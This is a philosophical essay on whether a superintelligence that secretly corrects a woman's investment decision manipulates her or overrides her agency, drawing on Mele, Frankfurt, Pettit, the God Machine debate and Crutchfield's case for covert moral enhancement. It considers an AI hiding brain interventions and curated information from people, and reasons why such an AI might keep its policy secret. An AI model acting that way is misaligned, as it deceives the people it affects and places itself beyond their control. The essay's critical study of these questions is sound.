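Direct changes to the mind are harder to compare with the weather. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is just as talented but less devoted. The dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires psychologists who secretly brainwash her into having values like Ann's and remove the values that were holding her back. Beth wakes up eager to write. She could take the afternoon off if she chose to, and she approves of her new devotion to philosophy when she reflects on it.

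Beth now makes decisions in the same way as Ann. If autonomy depended only on how a person's attitudes fit together, both women would be autonomous. Harry Frankfurt held a view of this sort, on which a person acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. He accepted that someone with a manufactured character could be responsible for what she does. Mele concludes instead that a person's history matters. On his view, Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, because the psychologists bypassed the abilities Beth already had for examining and revising her values.

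A historical view must allow that nobody chooses her starting values. John Christman proposed in 1991, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it, provided nothing inhibited her ability to reflect. Beth would surely have resisted, but most people who learned to love their work in the ordinary way would not have.

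If the same test applies to the loss of a feeling, it probably counts against the dampening but not the article, since the woman would presumably have resisted only the dampening. But the dampening is a much smaller change than Beth's, because the superintelligence influences one decision, while the psychologists came close to replacing Beth's decisions altogether.

Derk Pereboom suggested testing how much the manipulator contributes to our judgments about such cases by imagining that a machine with no designer produced the same effects by chance. If a stroke had given Beth her new values overnight, she would seem just as cut off from the person she had been. So Beth loses her authorship mainly because of the bypassing, and the dean's part in it gives her someone to blame.

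### A power held in reserve

An agent can also have the power to change someone's mind and never use it. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide and can make him decide differently, but he prefers not to reveal his involvement. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

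Frankfurt argued that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise. Critics reply that Black can't be certain what Jones will decide unless something has already determined it. But even if Black is only a very good judge of Jones, Jones still made up his own mind. He remains the author of his decision although he has no real alternative. The reverse is also possible, since Beth, in Mele's case, keeps her options but loses her authorship.

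John Martin Fischer, in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), argued that even people who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. He later gave the example of a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of controls. She steers the car to the right, and the instructor, who would have turned it right if she hadn't, leaves his controls alone. She is the one driving, even though she couldn't have made the car go anywhere else.

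Gorin notes that Black does not manipulate Jones unless he intervenes. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that watches a thousand of the woman's decisions and alters three has manipulated her at most three times. The God Machine, an imagined computer that intervenes only when someone is about to form a gravely immoral intention, would leave most people in Jones's position most of the time, watched but not manipulated.

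Many people would still feel that something was wrong with all thousand decisions. Premise 2 can't explain that feeling, because it covers only manipulation that actually happens.

### Freedom under a kind master

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom does explain it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the slave can do as he likes only while his master lets him. Pettit calls unchecked power to interfere in someone's choices *domination*, and he defines freedom as its absence. He argued against Berlin that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he pleases.

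Interference can therefore occur without domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines giving a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and making the friend promise to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. When Pettit wants a drink that evening, the friend refuses to give him the key. The friend interferes with Pettit but does not dominate him, because the friend is acting on terms that Pettit set and can change.

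A superintelligence that could secretly correct anyone's decisions would dominate everyone, including the people it left alone. This would be true even if it meant well, just as a well-meaning master still dominates his slaves. Telling people about its power would not be enough to end the domination, because slaves usually know who their masters are. People would also need some way to control it, such as the ability to contest what it did or to switch it off.

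Concealment rules out that control, since people cannot contest a power they do not know about. But people who had never heard of the superintelligence would not try to please it, so concealment also spares them one of the usual harms of domination. Those who know they live under a master tend to flatter him, watch his moods and censor themselves. Pettit gives this harm a good deal of weight, and he expected domination to usually be common knowledge, with behind-the-scenes manipulation as an exception.

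This makes it harder to answer an objection from Carter and Matthew Kramer. They hold that a power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to prevent people from doing things, so a master who is almost certain never to interfere takes away very little freedom. One of Pettit's best replies is that a slave doesn't become free by charming his master into leaving him alone, even though the charm makes interference less likely. That reply doesn't fit a hidden master, because nobody can charm a master they don't know exists. So the case against a hidden and reliably kind power rests more heavily on the claim that no one should live at another's mercy. Many people find that claim convincing, but Carter and Kramer deny it.

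Even if Pettit is right, his theory doesn't support premise 2. The superintelligence dominates the woman to the same extent whether it sends her the article, dampens her enthusiasm or does nothing, so her being dominated can't show that one particular decision wasn't hers. Pettit's theory supports a separate argument, that nobody should have such power.

### Whether overriding agency is wrong

An influence can override someone's agency without being wrong. The Encyclopedia entry describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and teaches her to examine her own views. The student loses some autonomy in choosing the class and gains more later. Some people think the gain justifies the loss, and others think nobody may undermine a person's autonomy even to increase it, but both can agree that the teacher steered her choice.

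The relationship between the two people may also matter. Patricia Greenspan writes that autonomy is a less central concern in small-scale personal relationships, though it still places important constraints on them. A husband's harmless trick might therefore be more serious if it came from a government, or from a superintelligence the woman has never met.

Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing in a 2023 article that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply by Parmer (2024), goes through her examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters so that the sweaters seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, to provoke him into taking foolish risks. A police negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Each of them makes somebody reason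 worse. Gibert finds no wrong in any of these cases, not even a small one that something else outweighs, so in her view nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, for instance.

Parmer replies that manipulation is wrong *by default*, so anyone who manipulates needs a justification, such as a benefit that outweighs the objection or a circumstance that cancels it. Nobody apologises to a hostage taker for arresting him either, but locking people up is still wrong by default. The hostage taker has forfeited his right to go free, and he may have forfeited his right not to be manipulated in the same way. In games, the justification is instead that the players accept the conventions, which is why boxers may punch each other in the ring but not in the street.

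That answers Gibert's examples fairly well. Parmer is less persuasive when he points out that people also criticise trash talk, sharp negotiating and manipulative lawyers. Those critics may object to unfairness or disrespect, which Gibert can condemn without treating manipulation as wrong in itself. Parmer's point about Molly and Tom is better. Molly wants Tom for herself, so she tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that it looks arbitrary to recognise that right while denying a right not to be manipulated.

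The woman with the savings hasn't joined a game or taken a hostage, so neither of Parmer's exemptions covers what the superintelligence does to her. If it manipulates her, he would require it to show that saving her money was important enough to justify the manipulation. Gibert would ask which of her rights it had infringed. The dampening clearly infringes one, because people have a right not to have their brains altered without their consent. It is much harder to name a right that a true article about the business would infringe.

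## Secret correction by a superintelligence

According to premise 3, a superintelligence's secret corrections influence a decision and work only because they are hidden. Philosophers have debated similar interventions for more than a decade under the name "moral enhancement", which means changing people so that they behave better, for instance with a drug that increases sympathy. Both cases raise much the same questions about secrecy and freedom, although moral enhancement is mostly meant to protect other people, and the woman with the savings endangers only her own money.

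### The God Machine

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), John Harris, an early critic of moral enhancement, took his main objection from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man able to stand "though free to fall". Harris argued that if people could not choose to do wrong, there would be no virtue in their doing right.

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, answered John Harris with a thought experiment. A computer monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It acts only to prevent grossly immoral behaviour such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, or has just decided, the machine makes them change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft, because Savulescu and Persson think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and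 justified only when it prevents a greater evil.

The public could know that the machine exists even though each intervention is hidden. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, suggest that a democratically elected assembly could review the machine regularly, which would hardly be possible if nobody knew about it. Citizens would then know that it sometimes changes people's minds, but they would never know whether it had changed their own.

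If people knew the machine existed but not when it intervened, they would find it hard to know themselves. Suppose a man is so angry with his brother that he thinks of killing him, and an hour later he is ashamed of the thought. He can't tell whether he mastered his anger or the machine removed it. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises the problem that people seem unable to tell whether they or anyone else deserves credit for refraining from a terrible act. If the machine were completely secret, the man would not have these doubts, but he would take credit for what the machine did.

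The God Machine also differs from secret correction because it removes options. Persson and Savulescu note that the machine makes murder impossible, whereas the law punishes it. Their defence of the machine also doesn't extend easily to the woman with the savings. They would let people commit tax evasion, even though it has victims, so they could hardly approve of altering her mind to save her from a bad investment.

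### Whether freedom survives

Persson and Savulescu rely on Frankfurt's case of Black, who could have changed Jones's mind but never needed to. Someone who decides against murder for his own reasons is in Jones's position. The machine does not intervene, and he deserves as much praise as he would if it did not exist.

Harris replied that such a person is like a man in a room that he does not know is locked, who is certainly not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but they argue that if the man wants to stay, he stays freely, because the lock plays no part in his thinking. In a second version of the case, he does not know whether the door is locked and freely chooses not to check, since he wants to stay anyway. They say it would be peculiar if whether he was staying freely depended on whether the door was locked.

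This is a good argument about the people the machine leaves alone, but it doesn't apply to those whose minds the machine changes. They are like a man who gets up to leave and suddenly finds that he wants to sit down again.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that the machine takes away very little. Harris compared living under it to selling oneself into slavery, and they reply that it is more like accepting a social contract that imposes laws. In any case, they think the loss is worth it. Specker and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, quote their 2012 claim that any loss of freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". That may be true, but it justifies overriding a murderer's agency without showing that the machine leaves his agency intact. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, continued to press the point about agency, asking whether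 anything could properly count as moral enhancement if it denied people the chance to choose for themselves to try to be good.

Robert Sparrow thinks this exchange leaves out power. In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2014), he applies Pettit's example of the kindly slave master to the God Machine. The machine could use the same techniques to control any of a person's motives, so it dominates everyone, including people whose motives it never alters. Sparrow concludes that in removing people's freedom to fall, the machine "removes their freedom altogether". This conclusion goes too far if freedom comes in degrees, since people under the God Machine could still do far more than prisoners can.

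The elected assembly gives people some control over the machine, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow, because on the gravest questions the machine would control the assembly. Persson and Savulescu add that some acts, such as torturing innocent people, should stay on the forbidden list for good. If members of the assembly were about to vote to allow them, the machine would change the members' minds. They defend this by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power. Germany's present constitution also puts some principles beyond amendment. But a politician there who tries to abolish one of them finds out that the constitution forbids it and can go on arguing, whereas a member of the assembly would find that she no longer wanted to change the list.

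Sparrow also contrasts moral education with biological manipulation, following Jürgen Habermas. A teacher owes her pupil reasons if he asks for them, and he may answer with an argument that changes her mind. Someone who alters another person's brain treats him as an object and needs to consider only whether the method works. Sparrow holds that this difference would affect a person's freedom even if both methods left his brain in the same state.

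The dampening is clearly manipulation of the second kind. The article about the failing business is harder to classify, because it offers the woman reasons, and she can check its figures or write to the journalist. But she can't dispute the decision to send it to her, because she doesn't know anyone made one.

In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) argues that objections like Sparrow's may explain better than Harris does why the lost freedom matters, but fit less well with Neil Levy's parity principle. This is roughly the view that changes to a person's brain and changes to her surroundings should meet the same ethical standards. The principle is a useful check on the horror that brain interventions provoke. If the superintelligence had removed the woman's enthusiasm with a scent in her office, she would have much the same complaint.

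Diéguez and Véliz (2017) take a more favourable view of enhancement in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* They mention the God Machine only in passing, but argue against Harris that losing the option to do evil need not make anyone less free. Jane, who has a dollar to spend and buys chocolate, is no less free in a shop with ninety-nine items than in one that also stocks rat poison, which she has no use for. Enhancement might even reveal new options. A woman who hates her rival may think she can only leave town or kill her, until she calms down and realises that she could make peace.

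Diéguez and Véliz also cite an experiment on 60 Dutch students, in which electrical stimulation of part of the brain weakened their bias against Moroccan names. They argue that the stimulation bypassed the students' reasoning but gave them more control over their reactions. If so, bypassing someone's reasoning doesn't always diminish their agency.

But they concede that enhancement could "limit or nullify" a person's autonomy if it lacks her consent or is manipulative enough to bypass her capacity for reason. They think this is clearest in her first action afterwards, before she has had time to reflect on the change. The woman's decision about her savings may well be her first action after the dampening. Waiting a year would not help much, because she cannot reflect on a change she doesn't know about.

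They also suggest that an intervention that makes someone less inclined to do what she already disapproved of is not very different from a documentary. The woman approves of investing, but if she had long regarded her excitement as a weakness, dampening it would come closer to the help she wanted.

### An argument for secrecy

Parker Crutchfield, a bioethicist, argues that secrecy can be a moral advantage. His argument in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019) has four steps:

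1. If a safe and effective measure is necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", meaning the end of humanity or lives too miserable to be worth living, then it should be compulsory.
2. Moral enhancement is such a measure. Crutchfield assumes this and does not try to prove it.
3. A compulsory programme to protect whole populations is a public health measure, so the ethics of public health should govern it.
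4. By the standards of public health ethics, a secret programme is better than an open one.

He concludes that *if* moral enhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. In the programme he imagines, doctors give children the enhancement along with their routine vaccinations, and neither the children nor their parents ever hear about it.

Most of Crutchfield's argument concerns step 4. He says a secret programme would be more likely to succeed, because people can't refuse something they have never heard of, and nobody would suffer from knowing that the state had changed them against their will. It would restrict liberty less, because there would be no need for fines or prison. It would also be fairer, because the rich couldn't buy their way out. An open programme would be better for transparency and solidarity, and probably for trust, but Crutchfield thinks the values that favour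 secrecy matter more.

His claim that a secret programme would restrict liberty less is doubtful. Under an open programme, a determined parent could refuse and pay the fine. The state would not need to punish refusal under a secret programme, but only because it would have made refusal impossible.

Crutchfield divides the objection from autonomy into two parts. One is that people should reason independently of outside influence. He replies that unnoticed influences already affect moral behaviour. In one experiment, people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a lost letter. In another, people were less likely to help an injured man when a loud motor was running. If such influences are compatible with autonomy, a similar influence from a drug should be too. And if a compulsory drug does undermine independence, it does so whether or not people know about it.

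The other part is that people's values should be authentically their own. Crutchfield thinks secrecy helps here, because someone who knows that a drug made her compassionate will find it hard to regard her compassion as hers, while someone who doesn't know can embrace it.

But he admits that the new capacities "are in fact not one's own", so secrecy preserves only her belief that they are. Beth, the philosopher whom the dean's psychologists brainwashed into loving work, also embraced her new values, but this did not restore her authorship.

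Alexander Zambrano, in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* (2019), doubts that moral enhancement is a public health matter and argues that concern for autonomy favours an open programme. Crutchfield rejects both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). Zambrano's conclusion about autonomy seems right. A woman who doesn't know that a drug has made her more compassionate can't consider whether she wants to be like that. If she knows, she may distrust her compassion for a while and then decide to act on it, and the decision will be partly hers.

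Crutchfield also holds that people who know about their enhancement would not stay enhanced, because the knowledge undermines it. If he is right, covert enhancement fits premise 3 better than any other example, because it needs secrecy both to get past people who would refuse it and to keep working.

The second claim is open to doubt, though. Sparrow points out that a few glasses of beer can make people feel love where they would otherwise feel apathy. They usually know the beer is causing the feeling, and they feel it anyway. A drug for sympathy might also keep working after people learned they had been given it.

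In his 2021 book *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield argues outright that moral enhancement should be both compulsory and covert. But as he said in 2019, anyone who accepts his conditional and finds secret enhancement unacceptable can conclude that enhancement should not be compulsory either. Even if he is right that preventing the end of humanity justifies covert, compulsory enhancement, far less is at stake when a superintelligence protects one woman's savings.

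### Guardians that act for people's own good

Max Tegmark's "protector god", which intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, is closer to the savings example. That restriction rules out very little. The woman feels in control after the rescue, after reading the article and after the dampening, so a rule that protects only that feeling would allow all three.

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested a more restrained guardian, an "AI Nanny" that would watch over humanity for a limited time while people worked out how to develop greater intelligence safely. One of his conditions was that it be strongly inhibited from doing anything a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

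This condition allows secrecy, but it depends on what people would think of the act itself, which is a better test than how they feel afterwards. Most people would probably oppose secretly changing a woman's brain to protect her savings, and few would object to her coming across a true article. But because the condition relies on majority opinion, it would not protect the woman who would rather be reckless if most people came to approve of dampening investors' recklessness.

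### The rescue, the article and the dampening

Rescuing the business changes the result of the woman's decision but not the decision itself. The rescue is hidden from her, but it does not depend on concealment, because the new customer's orders would save the company even if she knew who had arranged them.

Her choice still matters, even though the secret correction may seem to disconnect it from its result. If she invests, she owns part of a healthy company, and if she doesn't, she keeps her cash. A person's decisions never determine their results alone. If the customer had turned up by luck, nobody would say that luck had overridden her agency.

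To rescue the business, however, the superintelligence has to steer a customer towards it, and customers make decisions too. It might do this by making sure the customer sees an honest catalogue, or by tampering with a purchasing manager's brain. So the rescue can override the agency of somebody the woman has never met, even if it doesn't override hers.

The article influences her decision, and its source and purpose are hidden. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition, but the article would influence her at least as much if she knew who had sent it, so premise 3 is false in this case. The article gives her a reason she can check, so it doesn't override her agency, and at worst the superintelligence has wronged her by acting without her knowledge.

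The dampening influences her decision without her knowledge. Something like it may already be possible on a small scale. Savulescu and Persson mention evidence that magnetic stimulation of the brain can affect how people make choices without their noticing. The dampening needs to be secret only because she would refuse it if she knew.

Whether the correction tilts her decision or replaces it depends on the dose. A mild dose might leave her calm enough to review the accounts and invest anyway if she still liked what she saw. But a superintelligence that wanted to save her money would have no reason to stop there. It could predict how she would react and remove just enough enthusiasm to ensure that she chose not to invest. She would still be able to make the transfer, but the superintelligence would in effect have replaced her decision with its own.

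Keeping the dampening secret may also require the superintelligence to change more than one emotion. On a common view, what people intend depends on what they believe and want, so it is hard to change an intention on its own. If the woman still believes that the business is thriving and still wants to be rich, her sudden indifference will puzzle her. To stop her from wondering about it, the superintelligence might have to make her doubt the company or make her incurious about her own feelings.

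*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* presents an argument that consent is not enough, because techniques that act directly on attitudes make someone a "passive recipient", whereas therapy and education usually require her to take part. Sparrow is more lenient about people who use drugs to change themselves. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, and Sparrow remarks that he could instead have got too drunk to reach the helm. Sparrow seems right. If the woman asks for the dampening because she knows that she gets carried away, she is passive while it happens, but it carries out her own decision, unlike in the savings example, where nobody asked her.

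| Correction | Does it influence her decision? | Is it hidden? | Does it depend on concealment? | Does it override her agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Rescuing the business | No, only the result | Yes | No | No, though it may override the customer's |
| (b) Placing a true article | Yes, by giving her a reason | Its source and purpose are; the facts are not | No | No |
| (c) Dampening her enthusiasm | Yes, without giving her a reason | Yes, completely | Only to get past her refusal | Yes: it tilts her decision, and a strong enough dose replaces it |

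### Influence too strong to need hiding

Even the dampening may not depend on concealment. A burglar who could walk through walls would not need secrecy. Likewise, a superintelligence willing to dampen the woman's enthusiasm over her objections could tell her in advance, and might keep quiet only to spare her distress. In that case, it is not true that the dampening works only because it is hidden, even in the broad sense that covers burglars. Premise 3 is therefore false of it, and it is not manipulation under premise 1.

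The same problem arises without any tampering with brains. Imagine three influencers who want people to drop a risky investment, which 40% of them would drop anyway. The figures are invented. An amateur flatterer raises this to 60% as long as nobody notices what he is up to, but it falls back to 40% when people find out. A professional gets 80%, or 70% when people know. A superintelligence gets 99% either way. By the measure of dependence on concealment, the share of the effect that depends on secrecy is:

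- amateur: (60 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 100%
- professional: (80 − 70) / (80 − 40) = 25%
- superintelligence: (99 − 99) / (99 − 40) = 0%

Under a strict test, an influence is manipulative only if it would fail without being hidden. An amateur's influence would meet this test and a superintelligence's would not, because a more powerful influencer has less need to hide. This is the wrong way round, since the superintelligence leaves people with far less say in what they do.

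The figures alone do not show that the superintelligence has done anything wrong, because a sound argument also works when people know its purpose. If a friend proves to 99 out of 100 people that a business is bankrupt, they will be convinced whether or not they know she wanted to convince them. But she could not have proved this of a healthy business, whereas the superintelligence could put off 99% of investors whether or not the business was healthy.

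A defender of the superintelligence might object that it is benevolent and would use its power only against bad investments. People would then avoid failing businesses and invest in healthy ones, exactly as if they had reasoned perfectly. But their choices would follow the facts only because the superintelligence's judgment did. If it made a mistake about a company, they would make the same mistake, and nothing in their own thinking could correct it.

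One could try to repair premise 1 by saying that an influence is manipulation if it works only because it is hidden or because people cannot resist it. But a mathematician cannot resist a proof she fully understands, and showing it to her is not manipulation. The repair would have to exclude influences that people can't resist because they see good reasons. The irresistible influences that remained would move people whatever their reasons are, and would be objectionable whether or not anyone hid them.

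Susser and colleagues' broader definition is better in one respect, because it covers a superintelligence that steers people in secret even though it could do so openly. But the superintelligence would no longer meet the definition if it announced what it was doing and carried on as before. The definition also counts the article as manipulation, although the article interferes much less with the woman's agency.

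It is better to leave aside whether the dampening counts as manipulation. If it is strong enough, it replaces the woman's decision, and we can show this by looking at what it does to her. Secrecy still matters because it keeps her from objecting.

All this assumes that a superintelligence could steer people who know what it is doing, which the experiments with defaults cannot settle.

### Many corrections over a lifetime

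A single small correction may affect the woman no more than a sunny day or finding a dime in a phone booth would. But the comparison does not hold over a lifetime, because deliberate corrections can add up instead of canceling out as accidental influences tend to.

Suppose that each small influence makes the woman slightly bolder or slightly more cautious, always by the same amount. If 10,000 of them come at random, equally often in each direction and independently of one another, they will mostly offset each other. The typical net change is about the square root of their number:

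√10,000 = 100

So she ends up about 100 steps bolder or more cautious than she began. If a superintelligence makes 10,000 corrections that all push her towards caution, she ends up 10,000 steps more cautious, a hundred times as far. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because parents and advertisers also push in one direction for years, and a superintelligence might make the woman bolder on some days and more cautious on others. But a long series of corrections with one purpose can change a person in a way the weather almost never will.

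Repeated dampening could therefore change her character. The psychologists changed Beth overnight, so her colleagues might have noticed, but this woman would change so slowly that neither she nor her friends could say when it happened. Each dampening would leave her slightly more cautious and so slightly less likely to object to the next, until she approved of a way of life that she would have fought against at twenty. Persson and Savulescu avoid most of this problem by restricting the God Machine to preventing atrocities, which few people ever contemplate, but a superintelligence that corrected every serious mistake would have no such limit.

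Repeated rescues can stop people from learning from their mistakes. Harris made this complaint about the God Machine and moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu replied that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that some lessons harm the victims too much. That reply doesn't work for a superintelligence that rescues every bad investment, because no lesser failures are left to learn from.

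Say the woman thinks it equally likely that she is a good judge of businesses, whose choices succeed 80% of the time, or a poor one, whose choices succeed 40% of the time. She is in fact a poor one. She makes five investments, and the superintelligence secretly rescues every one that would have failed. If she takes the five successes at face value, the probability that she is a good judge appears to be:

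0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 97%

She now invests more boldly, and perhaps advises her friends. The first rescue left her decision alone, but together the rescues have given her a false belief that shapes her later decisions. This effect depends on concealment, because she would not count the rescues as evidence of her skill if she knew about them. So repeated rescues can become the kind of influence that premise 3 describes, although a single rescue is not. A defender of the superintelligence could say that it never intended to mislead her, which on Susser and colleagues' account would be enough to avoid the charge of manipulation. But a superintelligence would surely foresee the effect, and she would be just as wrong about her skill as if it had intended to mislead her.

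Constant rescue also weakens the connection between her decisions and their results. A single rescue is like a stroke of luck, but if every business she picks is bound to succeed, her choice hardly affects her savings and her care in choosing is wasted. Telling her about the policy would correct her false belief in her own skill, but it would also remove her reason to be careful. This is one reason a benevolent superintelligence might keep the policy secret.

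The articles do less harm as they accumulate, provided that the selection is fair. Someone who has read a thousand true and relevant articles can use what she has learned in decisions that the superintelligence never considered. But she may stop looking for information herself if what she needs always seems to turn up. People with well-informed friends run the same risk, but they know whom they are relying on. The woman cannot tell that a single source is choosing her articles, so she cannot check its selection against others.

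Leaving her alone has cumulative effects too. If she loses her savings at forty, she may spend the next twenty years taking whatever work she can get, with little say in where she lives. Preventing that one disaster could give her more control over her life, even though she would not know why she had been spared. A superintelligence that prevented every disappointment would not give her that control, because her decisions would then make little difference to how her life went.
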